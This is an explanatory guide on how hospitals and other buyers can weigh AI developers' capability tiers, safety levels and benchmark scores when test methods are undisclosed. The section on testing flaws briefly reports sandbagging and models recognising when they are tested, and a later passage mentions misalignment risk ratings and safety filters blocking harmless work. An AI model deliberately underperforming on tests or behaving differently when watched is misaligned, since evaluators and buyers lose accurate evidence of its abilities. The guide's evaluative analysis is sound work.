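# Using an AI developer's capability tiers, safety levels and benchmark scores before their methodology is disclosed

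## What developers' ratings are and why buyers depend on them

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, publish ratings of their models. A rating may be a test score, a finding that the model has or has not reached some dangerous level of ability, or a statement of the protections around it. Often the developer chooses, runs and scores the test itself. The ratings usually appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that system cards can give little detail about how the developer arrived at its results.

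Hospitals, banks and government offices are the *buyers*, and they still rely on these ratings when they choose a model or decide that its risks are tolerable. The *developer* trains the model and issues the rating. An *evaluator* is an outsider who tests the model or examines the developer's practices. Some evaluators see unreleased models by agreement with the developer, while others see only what any customer sees. A *regulator* is a public body that can make developers publish information or submit to checks, although according to NPR no law yet requires developers to use outside evaluators. Buyers often deal with a vendor, which sells a product that runs on the developer's model and passes along the developer's rating.

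### Scores, tiers and levels

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. In the simplest case, the *benchmark score* is the share of tasks the model solves, so 80% on a set of 500 programming tasks means it solved 400. People mostly use the score to rank models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 practitioners in research, policy and product work and found them comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. In product and policy work, they were much less willing to base real decisions on a benchmark. A high score did not guarantee deployment, though a low one could prevent it.

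A *capability tier* is a developer's statement of whether a model has reached a level of dangerous ability described in advance, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit evaluator, found twelve developers with published safety policies, nine of which set thresholds of this kind. Developers define their levels differently. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has two: High, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could open new ones. Google DeepMind (2025) has its own set of levels, to which it added a new kind in April 2026. Developers also use a good deal of judgement in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, and they approach the decision differently. METR quotes Microsoft's preference for qualitative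 thresholds, while xAI relies heavily on benchmark numbers.

A *safety level* names the safeguards that a developer says it applies, usually because the model has reached a certain capability tier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted, and that Anthropic has since replaced, tied each threshold to required safeguards. A high safety level therefore means that the developer considered the model dangerous enough to need those safeguards. It does not show a buyer that the model is good or that the safeguards work.

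### An invented purchase

Suppose a regional hospital wants a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision, to maintain the scripts that carry laboratory results into patient records. The IT department compares two products. Agent A's developer reports 78% on a public programming benchmark, and Agent B's reports 71%. The department uses these scores for selection and ranks A first.

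The security committee then asks whether the agent could damage the hospital's systems or help an intruder damage them. The committee reads in A's system card that the model has not reached the developer's upper tier for cyberattack ability, and approves the purchase with ordinary access controls. Last, the chief operating officer signs a risk acceptance form, which records that someone could misuse the agent, that the developer applies a named safety level, and that the hospital can tolerate the remaining risk.

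Nobody at the hospital has seen the tests behind these ratings. The seven-point gap between A and B may come from the software each developer wrapped around its model. A developer may have reported "not reached" after a month of hard probing or after an afternoon of it. The safety level may cover the developer's chat website but not the programming interface the hospital will use.

Buyers often get little performance information from vendors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed copies of a questionnaire that US state and local governments give to AI vendors. It has 23 open questions, some of them about performance. In 21 of the 39, the vendor gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 named a measure. One vendor that gave a figure reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used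 a public dataset. These vendors sell products such as permit-review tools and chatbots for residents, so the findings are weak evidence about the largest developers, whose system cards contain many numbers. They do show that a vendor may disclose little when disclosure is voluntary and the form also serves as advertising.

### Why the buyer cannot simply check

The developer holds most of the evidence that would settle the hospital's doubts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but keep much of this undisclosed. Some of the secrecy protects the tests. Once the questions circulate, they can end up in training data, and the next model may score well because it has already seen them.

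The hospital could test the product it can buy, but the developer may have rated a different model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect public products to reveal less over time, because developers may keep some dangerous systems in-house or give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails. Results for the same model can also vary with the *harness*, the software around it during a test, which includes its prompts, tools, memory handling and limits on attempts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the harness can change performance significantly, and that companies weigh telling evaluators about it against the security risk.

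Some material should not be published at all. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives examples: detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on completing critical steps of an attack, or on little-known properties of particular pathogens. A developer has good reason to withhold these details, but a buyer can't tell from outside whether a developer is withholding material for that reason or for convenience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 50% for replication by third parties, because the company promised to publish key evaluation material with sensitive information removed but did not require anyone else to replicate the results.

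Time and skill are also limited, even among specialists. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. NPR reports that it got four and narrowed its assessment. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A hospital has no such agreement and no staff who could use one. The public agencies that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed said they may lack the expertise to interpret detailed disclosures even when they get them. Many rely instead on general information security certificates, which do not cover how a model behaves.

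### Two errors

The hospital may overestimate the agent's ability and find that a tool that scored 78% on the benchmark breaks every third script. It may also underestimate the danger, because the model can do more harm than its tier suggests or the safeguards stop less than the safety level indicates. The chief operating officer would then have accepted a risk she did not know about. Complaints reveal the first error within weeks, but the second may go unnoticed until there is an incident.

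Flaws in testing can make a model's scores too high or too low. Bengio and colleagues describe multiple-choice benchmarks on which models reach the right answer through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. They also describe models that perform worse in tests than in other settings, a pattern called *sandbagging* that researchers have seen in experiments, and models that increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation produces a low score, which looks bad on a programming benchmark but reassuring on a test of cyberattack ability.

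A developer therefore has a commercial reason to want high scores on benchmarks and low ones on tests for dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and they mention pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that any given rating is wrong. Developers have sometimes reported against their own interest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced before release, on preliminary evidence, that Astra "may meet" the company's Critical tier for cybersecurity. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons. Still, a buyer who doesn't know the method should mark a benchmark score down and treat a reassuring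 tier as possibly too low.

### The buyer's deployment is a different question

Even if both ratings were correct, they would not describe the hospital's laboratory scripts. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which met the expectations created by their measured accuracy. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

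Results in finance are similar. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) ranked models separately for different areas of banking and found that the order changed substantially between areas, so a single overall score could lead a compliance department to choose the wrong product. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026) tested six models on Nigerian financial messages. GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 81.8% of the genuine bank communications, and Mistral Small had a harmful output rate of 99.4% before any remedy was applied. General safety benchmarks would not have revealed these failures because they contain no messages of that kind. Neither model is near today's frontier, but a stronger model would not fix this gap in the benchmarks.

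The whole Nigerian exercise cost less than 2.50 US dollars in model fees, so a buyer can afford to address the first error by trying the product on its own work. The hospital could run Agent A on copies of fifty old scripts and learn a good deal about fit, but almost nothing about whether the developer put the model in the right tier for cyberattack ability. Local trials also have limits. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared models for a Norwegian procurement case that had no ready-made benchmark. It describes its scores as specific to one fixed set of questions, one marking scheme and one judge, and as input for expert review, "not deployment clearance".

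Tiers also don't cover the deployment because developers set their thresholds around severe or catastrophic harm, such as mass-casualty weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. An agent that drops a column of potassium values without warning could injure patients without coming near any of those thresholds. The developer's decision to release a model doesn't settle how much risk the hospital should tolerate, either. Bengio and colleagues observe that some companies express their tolerance as marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that adds little risk worldwide can still add a lot at one hospital. The same report finds no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept risk before release.

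### Four states of a result

How much buyers can rely on a rating depends on how closely anyone outside the developer has been able to examine it. There are four possible cases.

| State | What has happened | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | The developer has stated the result, but not enough of the method for an outsider to interpret it or repeat the test | Almost anything, including what the test measured |
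| Disclosed | The developer has published the method or shown it in confidence | The developer may have made mistakes or reported only its better runs |
| Reproduced | Someone else has run the test on the same model and got a similar result | The test may measure the wrong thing |
| Audited | A qualified outside party with access to non-public information has examined the claim and reported a conclusion | The auditor may have seen too little, or the model may have changed since |

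Whether a score counts as disclosed depends on the reader. If A's developer shows the hospital its test settings under a confidentiality agreement, the 78% counts as disclosed for the hospital but not for anyone else. The states also don't have to be reached in order, because an auditor can confirm a claim without the public ever seeing the method. Brundage and colleagues propose audits largely for that purpose. They distinguish *verification*, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from *evaluation*, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. An audit may do either or both, at different levels of assurance.

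Most published results lack some of the details needed to rerun the test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each included a minimal set of these details. At least one was missing in 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The missing details were usually the limit on answer length and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. For tests of agents, the kind of product the hospital is buying, every combination lacked the evaluation's plan and limits. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties supplied on average 16.6% of the basic details and the developers supplied none.

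Published scores are rarely reproduced. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 181 groups of results in which separate organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the cut-off doesn't account for chance variation between runs, and the 181 groups are a small, unrepresentative part of the collection. Among all pairs with more than one kind of reporter, 7.2% differed by that much. On either count, a second measurement sometimes changes a score by about as much as the gap between Agent A and Agent B.

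### What "provisional" means

A buyer who ignores a rating because its methodology is undisclosed loses information, since even a developer's own test can reveal that a model is weak or dangerous. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on the safety of its models. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers deciding whether to wait for better evidence face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may mean acting wrongly and waiting leaves people exposed. A buyer such as a hospital whose old scripts are failing has the same problem on a smaller scale.

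A third course is to use a rating *provisionally*. The buyer relies on it for one named decision, although the developer has not shown its basis, and writes down a discount, conditions and an expiry date. All three are needed, because a buyer that applies no discount has simply accepted the rating, and temporary use becomes permanent if no expiry date is set.

The hospital's *discount* might be to treat A and B as equal until both have worked through the fifty old scripts, and to plan as if A's model were one tier above the one stated. The *conditions* might be that the agent works only on copies of the data, that a programmer approves each change, and that the vendor reports any new version before switching to it. The *expiry date* might be ninety days from signature or the day the model changes, whichever comes first.

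The closest existing model for this comes from auditing. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and the conditions under which they are valid, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If the findings of an independent auditor with inside access should expire, there is even less reason to rely indefinitely on a number from a system card. The chief operating officer's form would then need one more line for the date her approval ends unless someone at the hospital renews it.

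## Stating exactly what a rating claims

The hospital's security committee approved Agent A based on one phrase, "upper tier not reached". That phrase alone is not enough to judge how much to discount the rating, because it doesn't specify which model the developer tested, under what conditions, or against what wording of the tier. The first step is to rewrite the phrase as a full claim, using the developer's own documents, and mark each part *stated*, *implied* or *missing*. A part is stated if the reader can copy it directly from the documents, and implied if the reader has to infer it from something else the developer wrote. The reader should record the source of each implied part.

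A full claim answers eight questions:

1. Which version did the developer test? Developers save *snapshots* of a model during training and may test several.
2. In what configuration did it run? This covers the harness, the tools and the effort setting, which governs how much reasoning the model does on a task.
3. Were the safeguards on or off? Some tests use a "helpful-only" version, which has none.
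4. What are the exact words of the threshold?
5. What evidence does the developer offer?
6. What rule led from the evidence to the rating?
7. Who made the decision?
8. On what date?

A rating can depend on which configuration of a model was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted customers get direct access to it. Anthropic describes its main risk tests as tests of Mythos, which a hospital is less likely to have than Fable.

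A developer can also route some requests to a different model from the one it rated. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 go to the older Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send high-risk traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. If the hospital asks its agent to look for security holes in the laboratory scripts, the answer may come from a model other than the one whose rating the committee read.

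The date matters because developers adjust safeguards after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A description written at launch would have been out of date by August.

The same questions apply to a benchmark score, with the test's marking rule in place of the threshold. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work" and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Anthropic names the models, but a buyer still has to find out which tasks count as "most work" and at what effort setting the claim holds.

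### The current tiers

OpenAI assigns a separate tier for each area of risk. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treats the model as High in biology and cybersecurity, but finds that it does not reach High in AI self-improvement. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. This wording comes from Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, so a buyer should check it against OpenAI's framework before copying it onto a form. The tier above High is Critical, which OpenAI warned Astra might meet.

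Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 fully defines the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy existing types of weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. CB-2 is harder to reach, and it also describes a different danger, posed by different people.

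Many buyers will be more familiar with Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the policy Anthropic followed until February 2026, these were numbered standards of protection that grew stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic still uses the name under its new policy. It treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and applied what it calls "ASL-3 protections". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also reads the new policy as keeping the ASL-3 measures in place for Anthropic's models. A vendor's slide that reads "ASL-3" therefore gives the safety level but not the capability tier, which the buyer still has to ask for.

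Google DeepMind uses *critical capability levels*, which it associates with a heightened risk of severe harm. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 3.0 of the company's framework has a single grade of threshold in every area except instrumental reasoning, which has numbered levels for a model's capacity to work around human control. The wording is also looser than in version 2.0, which gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI speeding up AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

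Readers can't rank these tiers against each other, because "High in cybersecurity" and "CB-1" concern different harms. Even for the same harm, developers may assume different attackers or measure from different baselines. Google DeepMind assesses its levels relative to "widely available" models, so a skill that meets a level this year might not meet it next year, once other models have it too. The absence of a tier isn't evidence of low risk. Anthropic, for example, reports its cyber tests in a separate chapter from its threshold evaluations, and the summaries of its recent system cards give no cyber tier.

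Comparisons between one company's models also need care, because its thresholds can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. Two models rated below CB-2 may therefore have been judged against different wordings of that threshold. A buyer can rank two models by tier only if the same developer judged both against the same text.

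### Reached, not reached, and the ground between

Suppose a developer could measure dangerous ability on a scale, with a tier's threshold at 100. If its tests put a model between 110 and 130, the model has *reached* the tier. If they put it between 60 and 80, the model has *not reached* it. If they put it between 85 and 115, the developer *cannot rule out* that the model has reached it. A careful developer would then switch on the safeguards and leave the question open, which is what *treated as reached, as a precaution* means. A less careful one could report the same result as "not reached" because nobody has proved that the model reached the tier.

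Real thresholds rarely have numbers, so the reader has to rely on the developer's choice of verb. OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but wrote that it "does not reach" High. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability in the model's successor but could not rule it out. The change in label doesn't establish that the newer model can do what the threshold describes.

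Anthropic's wording about CB-1 has varied. In July it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, and that Opus 5 was more capable than earlier models it had "conservatively treated" as passing. On 1 September it wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities. Three weeks later it returned to the weaker wording and said it was treating Opus 5.5 as having them. A buyer should copy the developer's verb exactly and should not take a firmer verb as a sign of new evidence unless the developer provides that evidence.

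### Two ratings written out

The table covers only the short passages where OpenAI and Anthropic announced their ratings of GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 5.5. A part missing from an announcement may appear later in the same system card, so readers should check there before asking the vendor.

| Part of the claim | GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | Claude Opus 5.5, CB-1 but not CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
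| Version | Name stated, snapshot missing | Name stated, snapshot missing |
| Configuration | Missing | Missing |
| Safeguards | Stated for release, missing for the tests | Stated for release, missing for the tests |
| Threshold wording | Implied by reference to the framework | Stated in brief |
| Evidence | Stated to be inconclusive, tests missing | Stated in outline |
| Decision rule | Stated: treat as High if High cannot be ruled out | Implied: compare with a model already placed below CB-2 |
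| Decision-maker | Implied ("we") | Implied ("we") |
| Date | Implied by the release | Stated: 22 September 2026 |

In February 2026, OpenAI applied its High-tier cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that the model, in some unstated configuration, meets the High threshold. OpenAI did not claim to have shown that the model meets it, so the rating is more a decision than a finding. A vendor who shortens this to "rated High for cyber" omits that uncertainty, which is the most important part of the claim.

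Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 bases its CB-2 verdict on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept it below the threshold. The value of such a comparison depends on the evidence behind it, and the July card for Opus 5 gives some indication of what that evidence looks like. Opus 5 did well on the automated biology tests, and its average on an RNA sequence design task beat the 75th percentile of the 57 human specialists who had attempted it. Anthropic nevertheless placed it below CB-2, partly because of a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in the other.

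Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run this experiment at scale. Three runs are weak evidence for a conclusion about novel weapons, particularly since Opus 5 failed by getting stuck checking its own work, which a better harness might fix. "Not CB-2" here means that Anthropic weighed mixed evidence and judged the model less useful than another one it had already cleared.

Anthropic also gives Opus 5.5 a "low" rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. This is an estimate of risk, so it depends on the model's behaviour and the controls around it as well as its abilities. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Opus 5 in July, then raised it to "low" with Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

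The August *Risk Report* argues for the "low" rating through a chain of eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic's own threat modelling is sufficient. Much of the chain concerns Anthropic's internal use of its models, and one claim is that catastrophic harm from customers' use is unlikely by comparison.

A record that names an outside tester also needs to state exactly what that tester examined. According to Anthropic's launch page, METR tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) reports examining whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not assess alignment or set out to verify compliance with any Anthropic threshold, so recording "externally tested by METR" beside the CB-2 or misalignment rating would be wrong.

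### Whether an admission of danger deserves more trust

Courts have long given extra weight to statements that damage the person who makes them, since people rarely invent such things. A developer's statement that its model is dangerous deserves extra weight for the same reason, because the developer then has to build safeguards that customers run into, and regulators take an interest. A denial brings none of these burdens, so a developer might issue one whether or not it were true.

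Labelling a model dangerous has real drawbacks for its developer. OpenAI diverts some requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic accepted that the filters on Fable 5.1 would go on blocking some harmless work. But the label also advertises the model, because buyers of security tools will take strong cyber capabilities as a recommendation. IT Brief UK's launch coverage put GPT-5.3-Codex's High label next to the performance gains OpenAI reported on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic describes the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities it has released, and keeps the less restricted version for approved customers.

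Precautionary labels also rest on little measurement. Anthropic explains in the Opus 5 card that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that Anthropic may discuss the question in less detail. For chemical and biological risk, it ran only automated tests on that model. It held no expert red-teaming sessions, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and no uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. GPT-5.3-Codex did get outside measurement. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found strong performance on individual security tasks, but the model completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench benchmark. Irregular calls the model's High label "a conservative deployment posture".

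How far to trust a developer's admission that its model is dangerous depends on the rule the developer uses to decide. In an invented example, two developers each rate the same 100 dangerous models and 100 harmless ones. The first labels a model dangerous whenever it cannot rule danger out, so it labels 98 of the dangerous models and 60 of the harmless ones. Only 62% of the models it labels are dangerous, but only two of the 42 it clears are, or about 5%. The second waits for proof, and labels 50 of the dangerous models and two of the harmless ones. Its label is right 96% of the time, but about a third of the models it clears are dangerous.

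So a developer's statement that a model is dangerous deserves more trust than a statement that it isn't if the developer waits for proof before applying the label, and less if it applies the label as a precaution. This assumes competent and honest tests, since a developer that barely tests its models can clear dangerous ones under either rule. The hospital should still plan for danger when it reads "treated as High", because a 62% chance is enough to act on, but it shouldn't cite the label as a measurement of what the model can do.

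### Who decides, and by what rule

Few developers publish a decision rule that an outsider could apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

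Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to proceed with a model, so a reader can often identify who makes the decision. OpenAI's framework gives its leadership all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Anthropic's gave the final decision to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The study found far fewer rules that would bind these people. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none scored above 10% on setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Several companies also kept the option of judging their risk relative to competitors.

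These scores rate documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. SaferAI deliberately marked down discretionary wording. It had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and it scored Anthropic's old policy. The quoted wording is harder to dispute than the percentages, and because of it a buyer can't predict from a framework what the developer will decide in a borderline case. The blogger thezvi criticizes more recent practice in *Claude Opus 5*, complaining that models now reach the maximum score on Anthropic's tests of autonomy and that the company is "going on vibes".

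In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) proposed in November that the European Union's AI Office keep a public taxonomy of such judgements. It would list the steps in a model's life at which a developer has to make a choice that is not purely technical. Developers would add their decisions to the list, with the principles behind them, and the Office would not prescribe the answers. She argues that developers currently justify criteria they set themselves, and that outsiders can't compare one company's choices with another's.

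One of her examples comes from GPT-6 Astra's system card. When a model refuses a dangerous request during a capability test, the tester can't tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to comply. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, accepting the risk of overstating the danger to avoid missing it. Martino Lena finds this choice defensible, but objects that the card doesn't distinguish it from a technical detail.

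She also holds that better science alone won't settle such choices. It could settle a good deal about refusals, because a tester can run a helpful-only version, as Anthropic does, and see whether it succeeds. But in another of her examples, OpenAI released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and no experiment can determine how much loss of monitorability is acceptable. A taxonomy would expose such a decision, though a developer could still defend it in bland terms.

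A buyer can ask a vendor now whether refusals were counted as failures, and the answer belongs under the decision rule. If Agent A's developer counted them that way, "upper tier not reached" may mean only that the model refused the tasks.

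## Checking whether enough of the method has been disclosed

Now that the hospital's committee can write out what the developer means by "upper tier not reached", it has to check whether the developer has described the test well enough to support that claim. Even a long system card can omit an essential detail, so it helps to read it with a checklist.

Researchers from GovAI, METR, SecureBio, Stanford and elsewhere published a standard for reporting AI evaluations, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says the standard would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity, the area the hospital needs covered.

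STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. At most 23 apply to a typical test, because some are alternatives that depend on whether the marking is human or automated and whether there are human results to compare against. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a longer list for full credit. A card earns 1 point for meeting the minimum and most of the rest, 0.5 for the minimum alone, and 0 for anything less.

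### What a missing answer costs the buyer

*Threat relevance* is the link between the test and the danger. A card should state what ability the test measures, what kind of attacker it would help, and which scores would count as evidence for or against it. It should also include one sample question with an answer. Without these details, the buyer can't conclude anything from a low score, because the test may have measured something harmless. In one of STREAM's invented examples, science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below that very probably lacks expert laboratory skill, while a higher score shows only that the model needs more testing. Without knowing the cut-off, a reader couldn't interpret a score of 55%.

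*Test construction and scoring* covers the number of questions, their format, the origin of the marking scheme and how well the markers agreed. NAAIMES (2026), international guidance for outsiders who run automated tests, separates multiple-choice tests from open-ended ones, which evaluators tend to use where objective marking criteria are hard to define. An open-ended score therefore depends more on the marker. A buyer also needs to know the number of questions to judge how precise a score is. If Agent A's 78% came from 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. If it came from 100, the margin is about 8 points, which is more than A's lead over B.

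Problems with *elicitation* are the most likely reason for a reassuring tier to be wrong. The card should state the exact version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and limits used. Without these details, the buyer can't infer from a low score that the model lacks an ability, since it may have refused the tasks or the testers may not have tried hard. Testing without safeguards may also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also made it less able. STREAM describes testing both versions as ideal.

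Under *model performance*, a card should give the average or best score, whichever suits the test, with the number of runs, a margin of error and any results under other conditions. Without the margin, a buyer can't tell whether a difference between two models is real or just noise. Buyers who see only the average may miss the worst case, and for weapons a single good answer can matter more than fifty mediocre ones. In another invented example in STREAM, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run.

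*Baselines* are results to compare a model's score with, preferably those of human experts. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become worrying. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and the differences on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error. The experts took a harder version of one test, which favors the model, but the comparison still gives a very different impression from Google DeepMind's report.

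A developer can also compare a model with a stronger one. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as no advance on the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. STREAM allows such comparisons for models behind the frontier, but warns that if the comparison model grows more dangerous every year, it is no longer reassuring that a new model is no worse than the last one.

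*Interpretation* covers how the results led to the rating. The card should explain how much each test counted, which results would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer decided this before testing. Otherwise, the buyer can't tell whether any result would have produced a different tier. The group also covers disagreements among staff, how long they had to consider the results before release, and a forecast for the next few months, which would help the hospital set an expiry date.

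### How three developers scored

Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had helped write STREAM, applied it in October 2025, when version 1 was still the latest. They graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded separately, and then all three settled the differences. They sent the grades to the companies so that they could object.

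OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about making biological weapons. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by at least one report. Each developer left out information that a competitor published. All three used some version of the same virology test, for example, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals and no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores and no confidence intervals.

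None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. No report printed a sample question, described elicitation in full or specified which results would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and without a sample, outsiders could not tell whether they tested factual recall or planning ability. OpenAI disclosed that it used a single-answer format for the virology test, but not how that choice could affect the results. OpenAI's o3 tied with its predecessor in that format but scored higher in the harder format that the test's makers later recommended.

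Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of their time, and they have the impression that reporting has improved since. The grades are of little use for judging a card from 2026, but they help show where cards tend to lack detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), published the following month, compares developers on much the same things, including the elicitation setup, human or model baselines, and numerical thresholds.

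### A first pass over one experiment from 2026

Anthropic based its "not CB-2" verdict partly on the protein-design experiment in the Claude Opus 5 card, so the experiment is worth grading. The table credits what Anthropic discloses about the task, its limits, the results and the verdict. "Open" marks something the reader still has to look for in the rest of the card, not necessarily something Anthropic left out.

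| Criterion | Disclosed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and threat | Replacing scarce experts for a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon | 0.5 |
| Results that rule the ability in or out | Open | 0 |
| Sample task and answer | Open | 0 |
| Size of the test | One project, 30 designs to deliver | 1 |
| Output and scoring | Protein designs; definition of success open | 0.5 |
| Origin of the marking scheme | Open | 0 |
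| Version tested | An early snapshot; its safeguards open | 0 |
| Safeguards and refusals | Open | 0 |
| Elicitation | 24 hours and $10,000; prompts, tools and harness open | 0 |
| Results | 17 designs in one attempt, none in the other | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | Two attempts; margin of error open | 0 |
| Other test conditions | Open | 0 |
| Reason for having no human baseline | Open | 0 |
| Other comparison | Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs | 0.5 |
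| Conclusion and evidence | Below CB-2, partly because of this experiment | 0.5 |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Open | 0 |
| Forecast | Open | 0 |
| Time to consider the results | Open | 0 |
| Uncertainties or disagreements | Anthropic had not run the experiment at scale | 0.5 |

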